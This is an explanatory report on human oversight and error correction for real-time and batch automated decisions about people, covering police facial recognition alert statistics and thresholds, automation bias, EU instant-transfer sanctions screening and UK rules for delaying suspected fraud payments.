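# Human oversight and error correction in real-time and batch automated decisions about people

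## Real-time and batch decisions, and the points where a person can step in

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people watch how a computer system decides about individuals, judge its outputs and can step in when an output is wrong. When nobody steps in soon enough, error correction means finding the wrong decision, ending its effect and repairing the damage. Public bodies and companies use automated systems to assess benefit claims, approve credit, screen job applicants and identify wanted people in crowds. Some systems rely on machine learning, and others apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, covers both.

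The systems also differ in when their outputs reach people. A real-time decision is an automated decision or alert that takes effect, or prompts someone to act, within seconds or minutes of the data arriving, such as a bank refusing a card payment while the customer stands at the till. A batch decision is one of many that a system computes together and an organisation releases later. For example, a benefits agency can compute thousands of debt notices in one night and post them the following week. Staff can hold, sample or withdraw the whole set before release.

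### Timing means the moment of effect

Both definitions depend on when something happens to the person, not on the computing method. In what police forces call retrospective facial recognition, they search a stored image database after an event for faces like one in a recording. Such a search can still affect someone quickly. The *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* on the British government's website describes a case in which a search produced an identification within 10 minutes and police arrested a man within 24 hours.

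The EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, classes remote biometric identification as "real-time" when the capture, comparison and identification all occur without significant delay, and as "post" otherwise. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page adds that nobody may avoid the real-time rules by building in minor delays. The test depends on how quickly the software identifies someone, which may be long before anyone acts on the result. If officers note a live match and visit the person a week later, EU law still treats the identification as real-time, even though they had a week to check it.

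Many systems mix the two speeds:

- A watchlist prepared in advance and used live. Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office body that polices immigration law in Britain, allows staff to load a watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment. Computer Weekly reports the same limit for the Metropolitan Police, which plans to mount live cameras on street furniture in London's West End by the end of 2026, with officers monitoring them remotely.
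- A photograph taken on the spot and searched in a stored database. An officer takes the picture on a mobile device and submits it immediately. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, calls this "near-real-time", and the Metropolitan Police has announced a six-month trial with a small number of trained users.
- A score computed in bulk and applied at a counter. A benefits office might score every claimant overnight and show the result to a clerk when one of them walks in.

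In each of these, staff can take their time checking the stored part but must check the live part on the spot. If a court has withdrawn a warrant and the name is still on the watchlist, the camera may match the right face and officers will still stop someone they have no reason to stop. Comparing the two pictures, however carefully, won't reveal that mistake, so someone has to find it when drawing up the list.

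### From data to correction

Every automated decision about a person runs along the same timeline, although the stages can be days long or almost vanish.

| Stage | What happens | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrives | A camera captures a face, or a file of incomes comes in | Whoever authorises the system, chooses its data and draws up any watchlist |
| Machine output | The software produces a score, a match or a draft decision | Whoever sets the threshold; a supervisor who can suspend the system |
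| Review window | The output exists but has not yet touched the person | The reviewer of the single case; in a batch, also whoever releases the run |
| Effect | Officers stop someone, a payment fails, a debt falls due | Front-line staff, who can cut the effect short; the person, who can offer proof |
| Notice | The person learns of the decision and the reasons for it | The organisation, by giving reasons that a person can dispute |
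| Challenge | The person contests the decision | The person, an adviser, an internal reviewer, a court |
| Correction | The organisation ends the effect and repairs what it can | The organisation, of its own accord or on a court's order |

The review window is the time between the machine's output and its effect on the person, when a human can still stop the decision. The EDPS treats this as the stage at which oversight matters most. Correction time runs from when a wrong decision takes effect until that effect ends. People may learn of a decision as it takes effect, as in a street stop, or beforehand, as when an agency writes to them before cutting their payments. Advance notice lets the person affected act as another reviewer, often the best informed.

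The people in the right-hand column do different jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, and a human on the loop as someone who oversees the process. An officer judging one alert is in the loop, while a manager who reads a sample from a batch of 10,000 letters before they go out is on the loop. The manager can find a fault common to all the letters without reading each one. *Humans in the Loop* also warns that regulators often add a person "sloppily" to fix an algorithm's weaknesses, without asking what new problems the combination creates.

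### One face on two paths

Take a single frame of video: a man's face as he walks past a camera.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time, so that officers can stop people at once. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) sets out the steps for British ports, where officers look for people who return in breach of a deportation order or who are wanted for immigration offences. The software converts each watchlist photograph in advance into a set of numbers called a biometric template. When someone passes the camera, the software makes a template of their face and compares it with those on the list, giving each comparison a similarity score. If no score reaches the threshold, the system deletes the passer-by's template immediately. If one does, the system raises an alert for an officer to review. The time available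 for review depends on how fast the person is walking and where the nearest officer stands.

An operator now compares the two pictures, and an engagement officer decides separately whether to approach the person. Under Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and the engagement officer makes the final decision, whatever the operator thinks. At ports, a police officer currently reviews the match, an immigration officer reviews it again, and a second immigration officer receives a description of the passenger and approaches them. This last officer may be relying on the other two officers' judgement of the match. A commander can suspend or end the deployment at any time.

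*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024. The Metropolitan Police's system had matched him with a person on the watchlist who was in fact his brother. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He brought a claim that May, and in December the parties agreed terms that included a payment to him, which came almost ten months after the stop and could not undo it.

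In retrospective facial recognition, police search a recorded image after the event, for example when a detective asks days later who a man in the footage is. Under the Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, each search needs a submission form that sets out its purpose. A trained user loads the still, the software finds the faces in it, and the user selects only those that the form covers. The software then compares the chosen face with a library, typically of custody photographs, and returns a ranked list of candidates. The user decides whether any is a viable match and whether to pass it to the investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting. According to the force's *MPS Retrospective Facial Recognition* legal mandate, it ran 7,745 searches in the first half of 2025 and passed on 3,147 matches, or about four for every ten searches. This ratio measures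 how often users found a lead worth following, but not how many of those leads were correct.

This second path leaves a long time for review, as a batch decision does, because nobody is standing in front of a police officer during the checks. It is not strictly a batch decision, though, since the officer submits one image and there is no run of thousands to hold back.

The two paths also put different people at risk. The passer-by bears the consequences of a wrong live match. A wrong database match doesn't affect the man in the frame but casts suspicion on somebody whose stored photograph resembles him, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out. That person may have been nowhere near the camera.

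Speed also affects the later stages. Immigration Enforcement deletes all personal data from a live alert within 24 hours, but its operators must log each alert, their assessment of it and the outcome. The deletion protects privacy, but a passenger who complains a week later will probably have to rely on the log, without the pictures.

### When an alert works like a decision

A refused payment is an automated decision because nobody acts between the output and the effect. An alert is a machine output that prompts a person to act on someone, but it is not the final decision. Immigration Enforcement relies on this difference when it describes its system as help for staff rather than an autonomous process. That description is fair to the design, but whether it is true in use depends on what officers do with the alerts.

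If a reviewer accepts every output, the results are the same as with no reviewer, only slower, and every machine error reaches the person the decision is about. The EDPS says that a process becomes in effect automated when an operator accepts an output primarily because a machine produced it. It recommends that organisations presume a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and organise their oversight accordingly.

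Its British example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. This is only weak evidence that they relied on the tool too much, since they should agree with it when it is right. To settle the question, we would need to know how often they rejected wrong ratings.

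Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and not look for evidence against it. The EDPS cites aviation research indicating that time pressure can make it worse, which is a particular worry for real-time alerts. Automation bias can also affect slower work. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

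Reviewers also let errors through for reasons unrelated to trust in machines. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override (reject or change) its output, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. So a record that staff accepted an output doesn't show whether they agreed with it, never looked at it, or were not free to refuse it. Thompson's case is different because the officers had doubts, but the alert still led them to stop him.

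### False alerts, missed cases and the threshold

A false alert flags the wrong person, or flags someone for something they did not do. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for police forces in England and Wales, classifies these alerts by when the mistake is discovered. If the operator rejects the match on screen within the review window, without anyone approaching the person, it is a "false alert", and the person will probably never know about it. If officers discover the mistake only after engaging the person, it is a "confirmed false alert".

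The opposite error is a missed case, in which someone the system is meant to find goes by without an alert. Setting a higher threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or decides against a person, produces fewer false alerts but more missed cases. The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off in the software behind the Police National Database, searching about 180,000 reference images. With no threshold, the correct picture came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. But a search without a threshold also returns the nearest faces when the person is not in the database, and a human must reject every one. At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the share of correct identifications dropped to 91.9%. The test photographs were generally good, so results may well be worse for blurred stills from a shop camera.

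How far a reviewer should trust an alert depends on the system's precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends partly on the base rate, the share of people processed who are what the system is looking for. Precision is easily confused with the College's false alert rate, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera. Even with only one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, most alerts can be wrong if almost nobody on the watchlist walks past, so an officer who knows only that rate can't reliably judge whether an alert is correct.

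### What speed changes

Real-time decisions leave less time for review and may cause harm that nobody can undo, such as being stopped in public or missing a flight. Batch decisions allow checking, but the same fault can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, as happened with the automated debt notices of Australia's Robodebt scheme.

A badly set threshold can repeat its error all day in a live deployment, as it can throughout a batch, but the live errors surface one at a time and a commander can switch the system off after the first few. A batch gives staff days to check the results, though they may not use that time. Delay can also cause harm. In the case from the government factsheet, early evidence from the quick search made it possible to protect the victim. The total harm of an error depends on how many people it reaches, how badly it affects each of them and how long it lasts,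 and changing the speed of decisions can improve one of these while worsening another.

EDRi, a European digital rights group, objected when the draft AI Act banned only live identification. Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* reports that EDRi saw no real difference for human rights between identifying someone immediately and doing so afterwards, and argued that later identification can be more harmful. More time for human review does not resolve this objection, which also concerns what the authorities may do with correct matches.

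## Choosing how fast a decision should take effect

Whoever sets up an automated system has to choose how long to hold its outputs before they affect anyone. They can use a short calculation to work out when extra review time prevents more harm than quick correction.

### A simple model

Expected harm = N × e × (1 − d) × (f + r × T)

If a system makes N decisions and a share e of them are wrong, it makes N × e errors. Reviewers catch a share d of these before they take effect. Each error that gets through does some harm f that nobody can undo, such as the humiliation of being stopped in public. It also does harm r, such as the loss of a day's benefit money, on each of the T days until it is corrected. The designer has to express f and r in the same unit, such as pounds or points on a scale.

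In this invented example, a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. In the real-time version, nobody reviews the decisions before they take effect, but the people affected notice errors immediately and staff correct them in two days. In the batch version, reviewers catch 60 of the errors first, but the other 40 last 60 days because people overlook letters and appeals take time. Each day that an error lasts counts as one unit of harm.

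| Harm that nobody can undo | Real time (d = 0, T = 2) | Batch (d = 0.6, T = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| f = 5 | 100 × (5 + 2) = 700 | 40 × (5 + 60) = 2,600 |
| f = 200 | 100 × (200 + 2) = 20,200 | 40 × (200 + 60) = 10,400 |

When f is small, most of the harm builds up day by day, so quick correction matters more than review beforehand. When f is large, most of the harm happens as soon as the decision takes effect, and only a check beforehand can prevent it. With these figures, the two versions do equal harm when f is about 37. N and e don't affect which version is better, provided both versions make the same number of errors.

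Which system does less harm also depends on how quickly staff correct errors and how many reviewers catch. With f at 5, the batch would do less harm than the real-time system if staff cut its correction time below 12.5 days, or if reviewers caught about nine errors in ten. With f at 200, the batch does less harm only because reviewers catch so many errors. If they approved everything, it would do 26,000 units of harm, more than the real-time system. So a designer shouldn't assume a value for d just because reviewers have plenty of time.

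### What the model leaves out

The formula counts only the harm from errors, but waiting also affects people whose decisions are correct. If all 100,000 people wait an extra day and each is harmed by a tenth of a unit, the delay causes 10,000 units of harm, slightly more than the 9,800 that the batch prevented in the second row of the table. Delaying only the doubtful cases would reduce this harm.

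The formula also uses averages, which hide faults that affect many decisions at once. Suppose 99 runs contain 100 errors each, and in the hundredth a corrupted income file makes 10% of the decisions, or 10,000, wrong. That run contains more errors than all the others combined. If a sample check misses the fault, correction will probably take longer too, because thousands of complaints would reach an office staffed for a hundred. Designers should therefore calculate the harm from a bad run separately.

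The same mistake also harms some people more than others. A refused £40 payment may be a nuisance to one customer and leave another without heating. A single average for f or r hides this difference, and an organisation may need a faster route for people who can't wait. The two kinds of error also need separate calculations, because wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly letting one through cause different harms, often to different people.

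### The choices

A designer can do more than choose between instant and slow. There are five main options, and one system can combine several of them.

- Act at once. This suits decisions that are easy to reverse, where the person will notice a mistake and can report it quickly. Nobody checks the individual case first, so the organisation depends on good data, a sensible threshold and fast correction.
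- Act provisionally. The decision takes effect immediately but lapses unless someone confirms it, for example when a block on an account ends after 24 hours. This limits T, though it does nothing about f. It also fails if staff confirm every block to be on the safe side.
- Hold for review. Nothing happens to the person until a reviewer has looked at the case, which can raise d. Everyone in the queue bears the delay, and the queue grows if there are too few reviewers, a problem of staffing that the next section works through.
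- Act at once only in the person's favour. A benefits system could approve clear claims automatically and send every proposed refusal to an official. Eligible people get their money sooner, but a wrong approval may later become a debt that the claimant has to repay.
- Move the check upstream into a batch. The organisation checks people or records in advance and uses the results when a transaction arrives. This gives reviewers time without holding up the transaction, but the results go out of date, as with the withdrawn warrant still on a watchlist.

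Delay does harm when someone needs the result by a particular time. A late rent payment can put a tenancy at risk, and a correct benefit decision that takes a month may come too late to prevent debt. A hold in such cases needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the limit runs out, because otherwise an unanswered review has the same effect as a refusal.

Payments illustrate most of these choices, because legislators in the EU and the UK have recently changed the time that banks have to act.

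### Ten seconds for a transfer in the EU

Banks and similar payment providers used to bundle most transfers and send them for settlement at set times. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires them to offer instant transfers in euro as well. The money must reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds of the payer's provider receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to receive such transfers since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. Those elsewhere in the EU must follow in 2027.

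Ten seconds is too short for an employee to investigate a suspicious match. This was a particular problem for sanctions screening, because many providers checked the payer and payee in every transfer against lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen. According to the regulation's recitals, this flagged a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which didn't involve anyone on the lists. Staff couldn't check the flagged instant transfers in time, so providers rejected them. In the model's terms, d was zero for these false alerts.

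Article 5d moves this check ahead of the transfer. Providers must compare their own customers with the lists at least once every calendar day, and immediately after any new or amended measure takes effect. While an instant transfer is under way, neither provider may screen the payer or payee again for these measures. Once a bank has confirmed that a customer only shares a name with a sanctioned person, it should no longer have to keep refusing that customer's transfers.

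Under the new arrangement, if staff wrongly conclude that a customer is on the list, the mistake affects the whole account and not just one transfer, so r may be much higher. Daily screening gives staff more time to investigate a match, but that time is limited because the regulation is meant to immediately freeze funds sent to sanctioned people. Providers therefore still need a quick way to correct a mistaken freeze.

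The ban on screening each transfer is also narrow. It covers only screening to enforce asset freezes and prohibitions on making money available to listed people under EU sanctions. Providers may still act during a transfer to comply with other sanctions or with laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, so a customer can have an instant payment refused because of a false alert under those rules.

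Other parts of the regulation use different forms of timing:

- Before the payer authorises a transfer, the provider must compare the payee's name with the name on the account. If they don't match, it warns the payer that the money may go to someone else. If they almost match, it shows the payer the name on the account. The payer can still go ahead. This puts a human check before the ten seconds begin, and the person making it usually knows whom they mean to pay.
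- If the payer's provider receives no confirmation within ten seconds that the money has arrived, it must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state. The deduction is therefore provisional, and the customer doesn't have to ask for its reversal.
- Customers can ask for a limit on the amount they send by instant transfer, either per day or per payment. The provider must refuse anything above the limit and explain how to change it.

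A business can also submit many instant transfers as one package. The European Parliament and Council require the provider to start separating the package immediately, and each transfer then has its own ten-second limit. An employer that uploads the wrong payroll file may therefore have little chance to withdraw it, even though it prepared the payments as a batch. Businesses may opt out of the name check for packages. An employer that wants time to review the file has to allow for it before uploading, or agree a later payment time with its bank.

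### Up to four business days for suspected fraud in the UK

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) normally require a British payer's provider to get the money to the payee's provider by the end of the next business day. Many payments arrive much sooner through Faster Payments, which moves money between British accounts almost instantly. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from a genuine customer.

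The British government responded by allowing providers to hold suspicious payments for longer. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 30 October 2024, apply to sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates. A provider may delay a payment if, by the end of the next business day, it has established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The delay is for contacting the payer or another relevant party, such as the police, and deciding whether to carry out the payment.

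If a provider receives an order on a Monday in an ordinary week, it has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for a delay. By then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful. The delay must end by Friday. An order received on a Thursday could be delayed until the following Wednesday, because weekends don't count.

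Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the provider must release a payment as soon as its enquiries show that it should, even if the full period hasn't passed. The guidance also distinguishes unusual payments from suspicious ones. A payment that is much larger than usual because the customer is buying a car may justify a question, but doesn't by itself justify a delay under the rule.

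An earlier draft of the guidance listed types of fraud and warning signs. Many firms objected that criminals change their methods, and that the list could lead providers to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep the list to protect legitimate payments. The regulator removed it and left firms to judge each case on objective facts. That makes sense when fraud changes quickly, but it makes it harder for customers to tell whether a bank had good enough reasons to delay a payment.

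The review is unusual because the person with the most information may be mistaken. A customer who trusts a fraudster may assure the bank that the payment is genuine and, if the bank refuses it, send the money through another provider. The guidance therefore allows staff to try to talk the customer out of paying, as well as gather facts. Bank employees who deal with these cases described the persuasion to the consultancy Frontier Economics as "breaking the spell". It probably takes a conversation, and the ten seconds allowed for an EU instant transfer are too short for one.

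The two rules also suit different kinds of facts. A bank can find out whether a customer is under sanctions before the customer makes a payment. Signs that a customer is being tricked often appear only when they try to pay, so an overnight check of customers would miss them. Banks can still do part of the work before a payment by looking for accounts that criminals use to receive stolen money.

### Who pays for the delay

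While a bank holds a payment, the regulator thinks the money should stay in the payer's account and earn any interest due, though the payer can't spend it. The bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, whether or not the payment goes ahead. For example, if a held payment makes someone late with a credit card bill, the bank pays the late fee. It doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses an investment opportunity. So the customer bears some of the irreversible harm, f, and the bank has less reason to take it into account.

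A delayed payment can also harm the payee. Respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority warned that a shop receiving no money may assume the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, even though the payment could still arrive days later. They wanted banks to notify the firms that set up such payments for customers. The regulator did not require this, but said it would consider the matter in its wider work.

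Before the rule took effect, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the British government's impact assessments, examined the Treasury's forecast in its opinion on *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The Treasury expected 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments, to raise a potential fraud alert. An earlier version had put the figure at 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. Not every alert would lead to a delay, since the bank still has to establish reasonable grounds.

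The forecast put the overall net benefit at £87.7 million. Of this, £86.3 million came from providers having to reimburse fewer victims, and £1.4 million from customers avoiding the excess that providers may deduct from a refund. The total did not include a monetary value for the time that legitimate payments would spend on hold, which the simple model also omits. RPC accepted that the conditions on using the rule reduced the risk of delaying legitimate payments, and noted that delays might affect small businesses more than large ones. It also wanted the Treasury to discuss alternatives to the three extra days, so the forecast can't show that four business days is the best limit.

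An invented example shows how much this missing cost could matter. A bank holds 1,000 payments, of which 100 are scams worth £2,000 each, and its staff stop half of the scams. This saves £100,000 but makes 900 legitimate payments wait. Before staff costs, the holds are worthwhile only if delaying a legitimate payment does less than about £111 of harm on average. Most customers may lose much less, but a customer whose house purchase fails could lose thousands.

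### What the evaluations have found

The European Commission must report by 9 October 2028 on how well daily sanctions screening prevents unnecessary obstacles to instant transfers. Providers must also report the share of transfers they reject because of these sanctions. Their first reports had to cover the period from October 2022, so the Commission should be able to compare rejections before and after the change. This comparison would show whether a smaller share of payments was blocked, but not whether providers were missing sanctioned people or how many customers had their accounts frozen by mistake.

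Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied a related UK policy that began in the same month as the delay rule. Since 7 October 2024, providers have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving providers share the cost. The evaluation found that the monthly value of these scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year.

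This figure doesn't measure the effect of holding payments. Frontier Economics considered the reimbursement policy a key driver of the fall, partly because scam losses dropped most at the providers with the highest earlier fraud rates. But the policy covered the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group, and firms had changed many controls since 2023. Some had introduced payment delays or ways to hold and release risky payments, alongside better monitoring and customer warnings. Losses from international scams, which the policy doesn't cover, also rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, so some fraud may have moved there.

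The evaluation is more useful for estimating what happens when a bank lets a scam through. Sending providers recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so most of the money could not be recovered once it had left. Many victims are still reimbursed, often quickly. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that in the 18 months to March 2026, providers closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. They repaid 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or 65% when Frontier Economics included scams that providers judged ineligible.

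For a victim who gets a refund, T may therefore be about a week, at least for the money. The bank still bears the loss, and the emotional harm can last much longer. In a survey cited in the evaluation, 85% of victims reported long-term effects. So f is high even where reimbursement works well, which supports holding a payment when there is good reason to suspect fraud.

There is less evidence about the effects on legitimate customers. Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments harder, mainly higher-risk ones such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad. It found limited evidence of serious wider harm, and the use of Faster Payments kept growing. But total use could grow even if delays badly hurt a small group of customers, so that growth is weak evidence about the people whose payments a bank holds.

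Banks should hold some of the missing data. The Financial Conduct Authority expects them to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment, whether the bank identified the payer as vulnerable, and whether it completed or refused the payment. Those outcomes don't directly show how many suspicions were right, because a deceived customer may insist on paying and a bank may refuse a genuine payment. To find out, the bank would have to check whether customers later reported released payments as scams, and whether they could show that refused payments were legitimate.

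## Estimating false alerts and the staff needed to review them

Reviewers can only catch errors if they have time to look at each output. Whoever plans the review needs to estimate how many alerts the system will raise, how many will be false, and how many people it will take to check them all.

### Working out precision

Precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × a)

Here b is the base rate. The detection rate, s, is the share of people being sought whom the system flags. The false alert rate, a, is the share of everyone else whom it flags. The formula divides correct alerts by all alerts.

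Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. A system that detects 90% of those 50 raises 45 correct alerts. If it also flags one in 1,000 of the other passers-by, it raises about 100 false alerts, so its precision is 45 out of 145, or 31%. The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000 for most live facial recognition, so this system's rate is at the suggested limit.

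The same arithmetic applies to a batch. A benefits agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 contain an error. Its software finds 800 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims, which is 4,950 people. Reviewers then have 5,750 claims to look at, and 14% of them contain an error.

### Two percentages from the same counts

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces and received 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the share of all faces scanned and measures the risk to a passer-by. False alerts made up 0.48% of all alerts, a figure that reflects the system's precision.

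The second percentage, precision, depends heavily on who walks past. If the force had scanned the same number of people but received only a hundredth as many correct alerts, it would have had about 21, along with the same ten false ones. Precision would have dropped from 99.5% to about 67%, even with the same software and the same 0.0003% figure.

People have argued over these two denominators since the force's first trials. According to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, independent researchers found that only eight of 42 matches in six early trials were correct. The force preferred to divide errors by all faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. South West Londoner reports from the deployment records that the share of wrong alerts has since fallen, from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

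Laboratory tests can be a poor guide to the number of false alerts on the street. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* describes a National Physical Laboratory test that suggested about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6. At that rate, London would have had about 525 false alerts in the year, but the force counted ten. The force was using a higher threshold by then, which probably explains part of the gap. The force can also count only the false alerts that its staff recognise.

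Other forces have published enough to make the same comparison:

| Force and period | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| London, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 4,646,590 | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.59% |
| Western Australia, 22 June to 31 October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
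| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

The third row comes from the Western Australia Police Force's web page *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which reports on the force's five-month trial and gives only the share of faces. The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), which counts "match attempts" rather than faces.

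An alert in Western Australia was about six times as likely to be wrong as one in London in 2024–25. Western Australia had twice as many false alerts per face and only a third as many correct ones. Even with London's false alert rate, about 1.5% of its alerts would have been wrong. Western Australia may have had fewer correct alerts because its watchlist was smaller. It had about 4,000 people on it, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, while London's had 17,000 or more.

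The Western Australia Police Force may have used the same software as the Metropolitan Police. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) proposed the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police uses, made by the Japanese company NEC. False alerts were more common per face in Western Australia, but there were only nine in one place and ten in the other, so the difference could be due to chance.

Small counts also make early results unstable. In the trial's first week, two of the 33 alerts (6%) were wrong. After about three months, the total was eight of 209 (3.8%), as Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports. That opinion piece argues that police should publish false alerts as a share of both scans and alerts. Publishing the counts too would let readers calculate either percentage and see how few cases it rests on.

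### Confirmed and unconfirmed alerts

The second row of the table sums 295 deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The force divides its alerts into "true" and "false", and each of these into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". The list contains 2,801 confirmed true alerts, 49 unconfirmed true alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts.

The list does not define its terms. Immigration Enforcement's policy, which follows the College of Policing's terms, treats an alert as confirmed true or false only after officers have engaged the person. If the Metropolitan Police uses the words in the same way, nobody checked the identity of the people behind the 49 unconfirmed alerts. They may have walked away before an officer reached them.

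Counting these alerts as true makes the false share look smaller. If all 49 were wrong, the share would rise from 0.59% to 2.3%. Another 13 alerts have no classification, and if they were wrong too, it would reach 2.7%. Two other rows contain one alert too many, which barely affects the result. The 2.7% figure is a worst case, and most of the 49 were probably correct, since almost all the alerts that officers checked were. But a force that left more alerts unchecked could report a very low false share without knowing whether that figure was accurate. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, says it saw people in London trigger alerts without officers stopping them, and that the police sometimes recorded these matches as true.

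All 17 false alerts are in the confirmed column, which under Immigration Enforcement's definitions would mean that officers engaged everyone who was falsely flagged. In the previous year, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged. Either operators in 2026 never recorded rejecting a match on screen, or the force uses "confirmed" differently. This matters for judging the human check, because a match that an operator correctly rejects is evidence that the check works.

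These counts exclude missed cases, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. To estimate how many are missed, Immigration Enforcement can put its own staff on a test list, called a Blue Watchlist, and have them walk past the camera in the crowd.

### Moving the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured how the threshold affects both kinds of error in software from Corsight, which supplies Essex Police. It used 2022 video of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, walking repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory searched for them in a list of about 180,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' own pictures. It divided the false alert rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000.

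The last column below applies the precision formula to these results, assuming that one passer-by in 2,000 is on the list.

| Threshold | Listed people detected | False alert rate, list of 18,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 28% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 47% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 72% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 90% |
| 63 | 83.1% | Below 1 in 20,000 | Over 89% |

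Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes about 96% of the false alerts, but the system then misses 13.3% of the listed people who walk past, up from 6.2%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whom the police are looking for, since missing a violent suspect does more harm than missing someone who failed to pay a fine. The real miss rate may be higher, because the laboratory asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones.

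A shorter watchlist also reduces false alerts, because each passer-by is less likely to resemble someone on it. In its calculation, the laboratory assumes that a list a tenth as long produces a tenth of the false alerts, with hardly any change in detection. So removing people whom officers have no current reason to stop can improve precision without raising the threshold.

The Metropolitan Police has used a facial recognition threshold of 0.64 since July 2024; before that, it allowed 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64 and that the Home Office has adopted it. South Wales Police also uses 0.64 and needs a full written rationale to go lower. Both forces use NEC's software, which scores matches on its own scale.

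Essex's threshold of 55 is on Corsight's scale, so comparing it with the 0.6 used for NEC's software doesn't show which force is stricter. The estimated false alert rates are a better guide, and they are close, at one in 5,700 faces for Corsight at 55 and one in 6,000 for NEC at 0.6, although the watchlists may have differed in size. Because the scales differ, a force that changes supplier has to choose its threshold again from new tests.

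Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* covers Immigration Enforcement's November 2025 trial at the port of Holyhead, which scanned about 7,500 faces at a threshold of 0.64 and produced no false alerts. The target false alert rate of 0.1% would have produced seven or eight, so the trial is good evidence that the system met the target. But the trial was too small to show whether the rate was as low as London's, because a system that wrongly flagged one person in 2,500 would still have about a one in 20 chance of scanning 7,500 faces without a false alert.

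### Differences between groups

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London in 2024–25 were Black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

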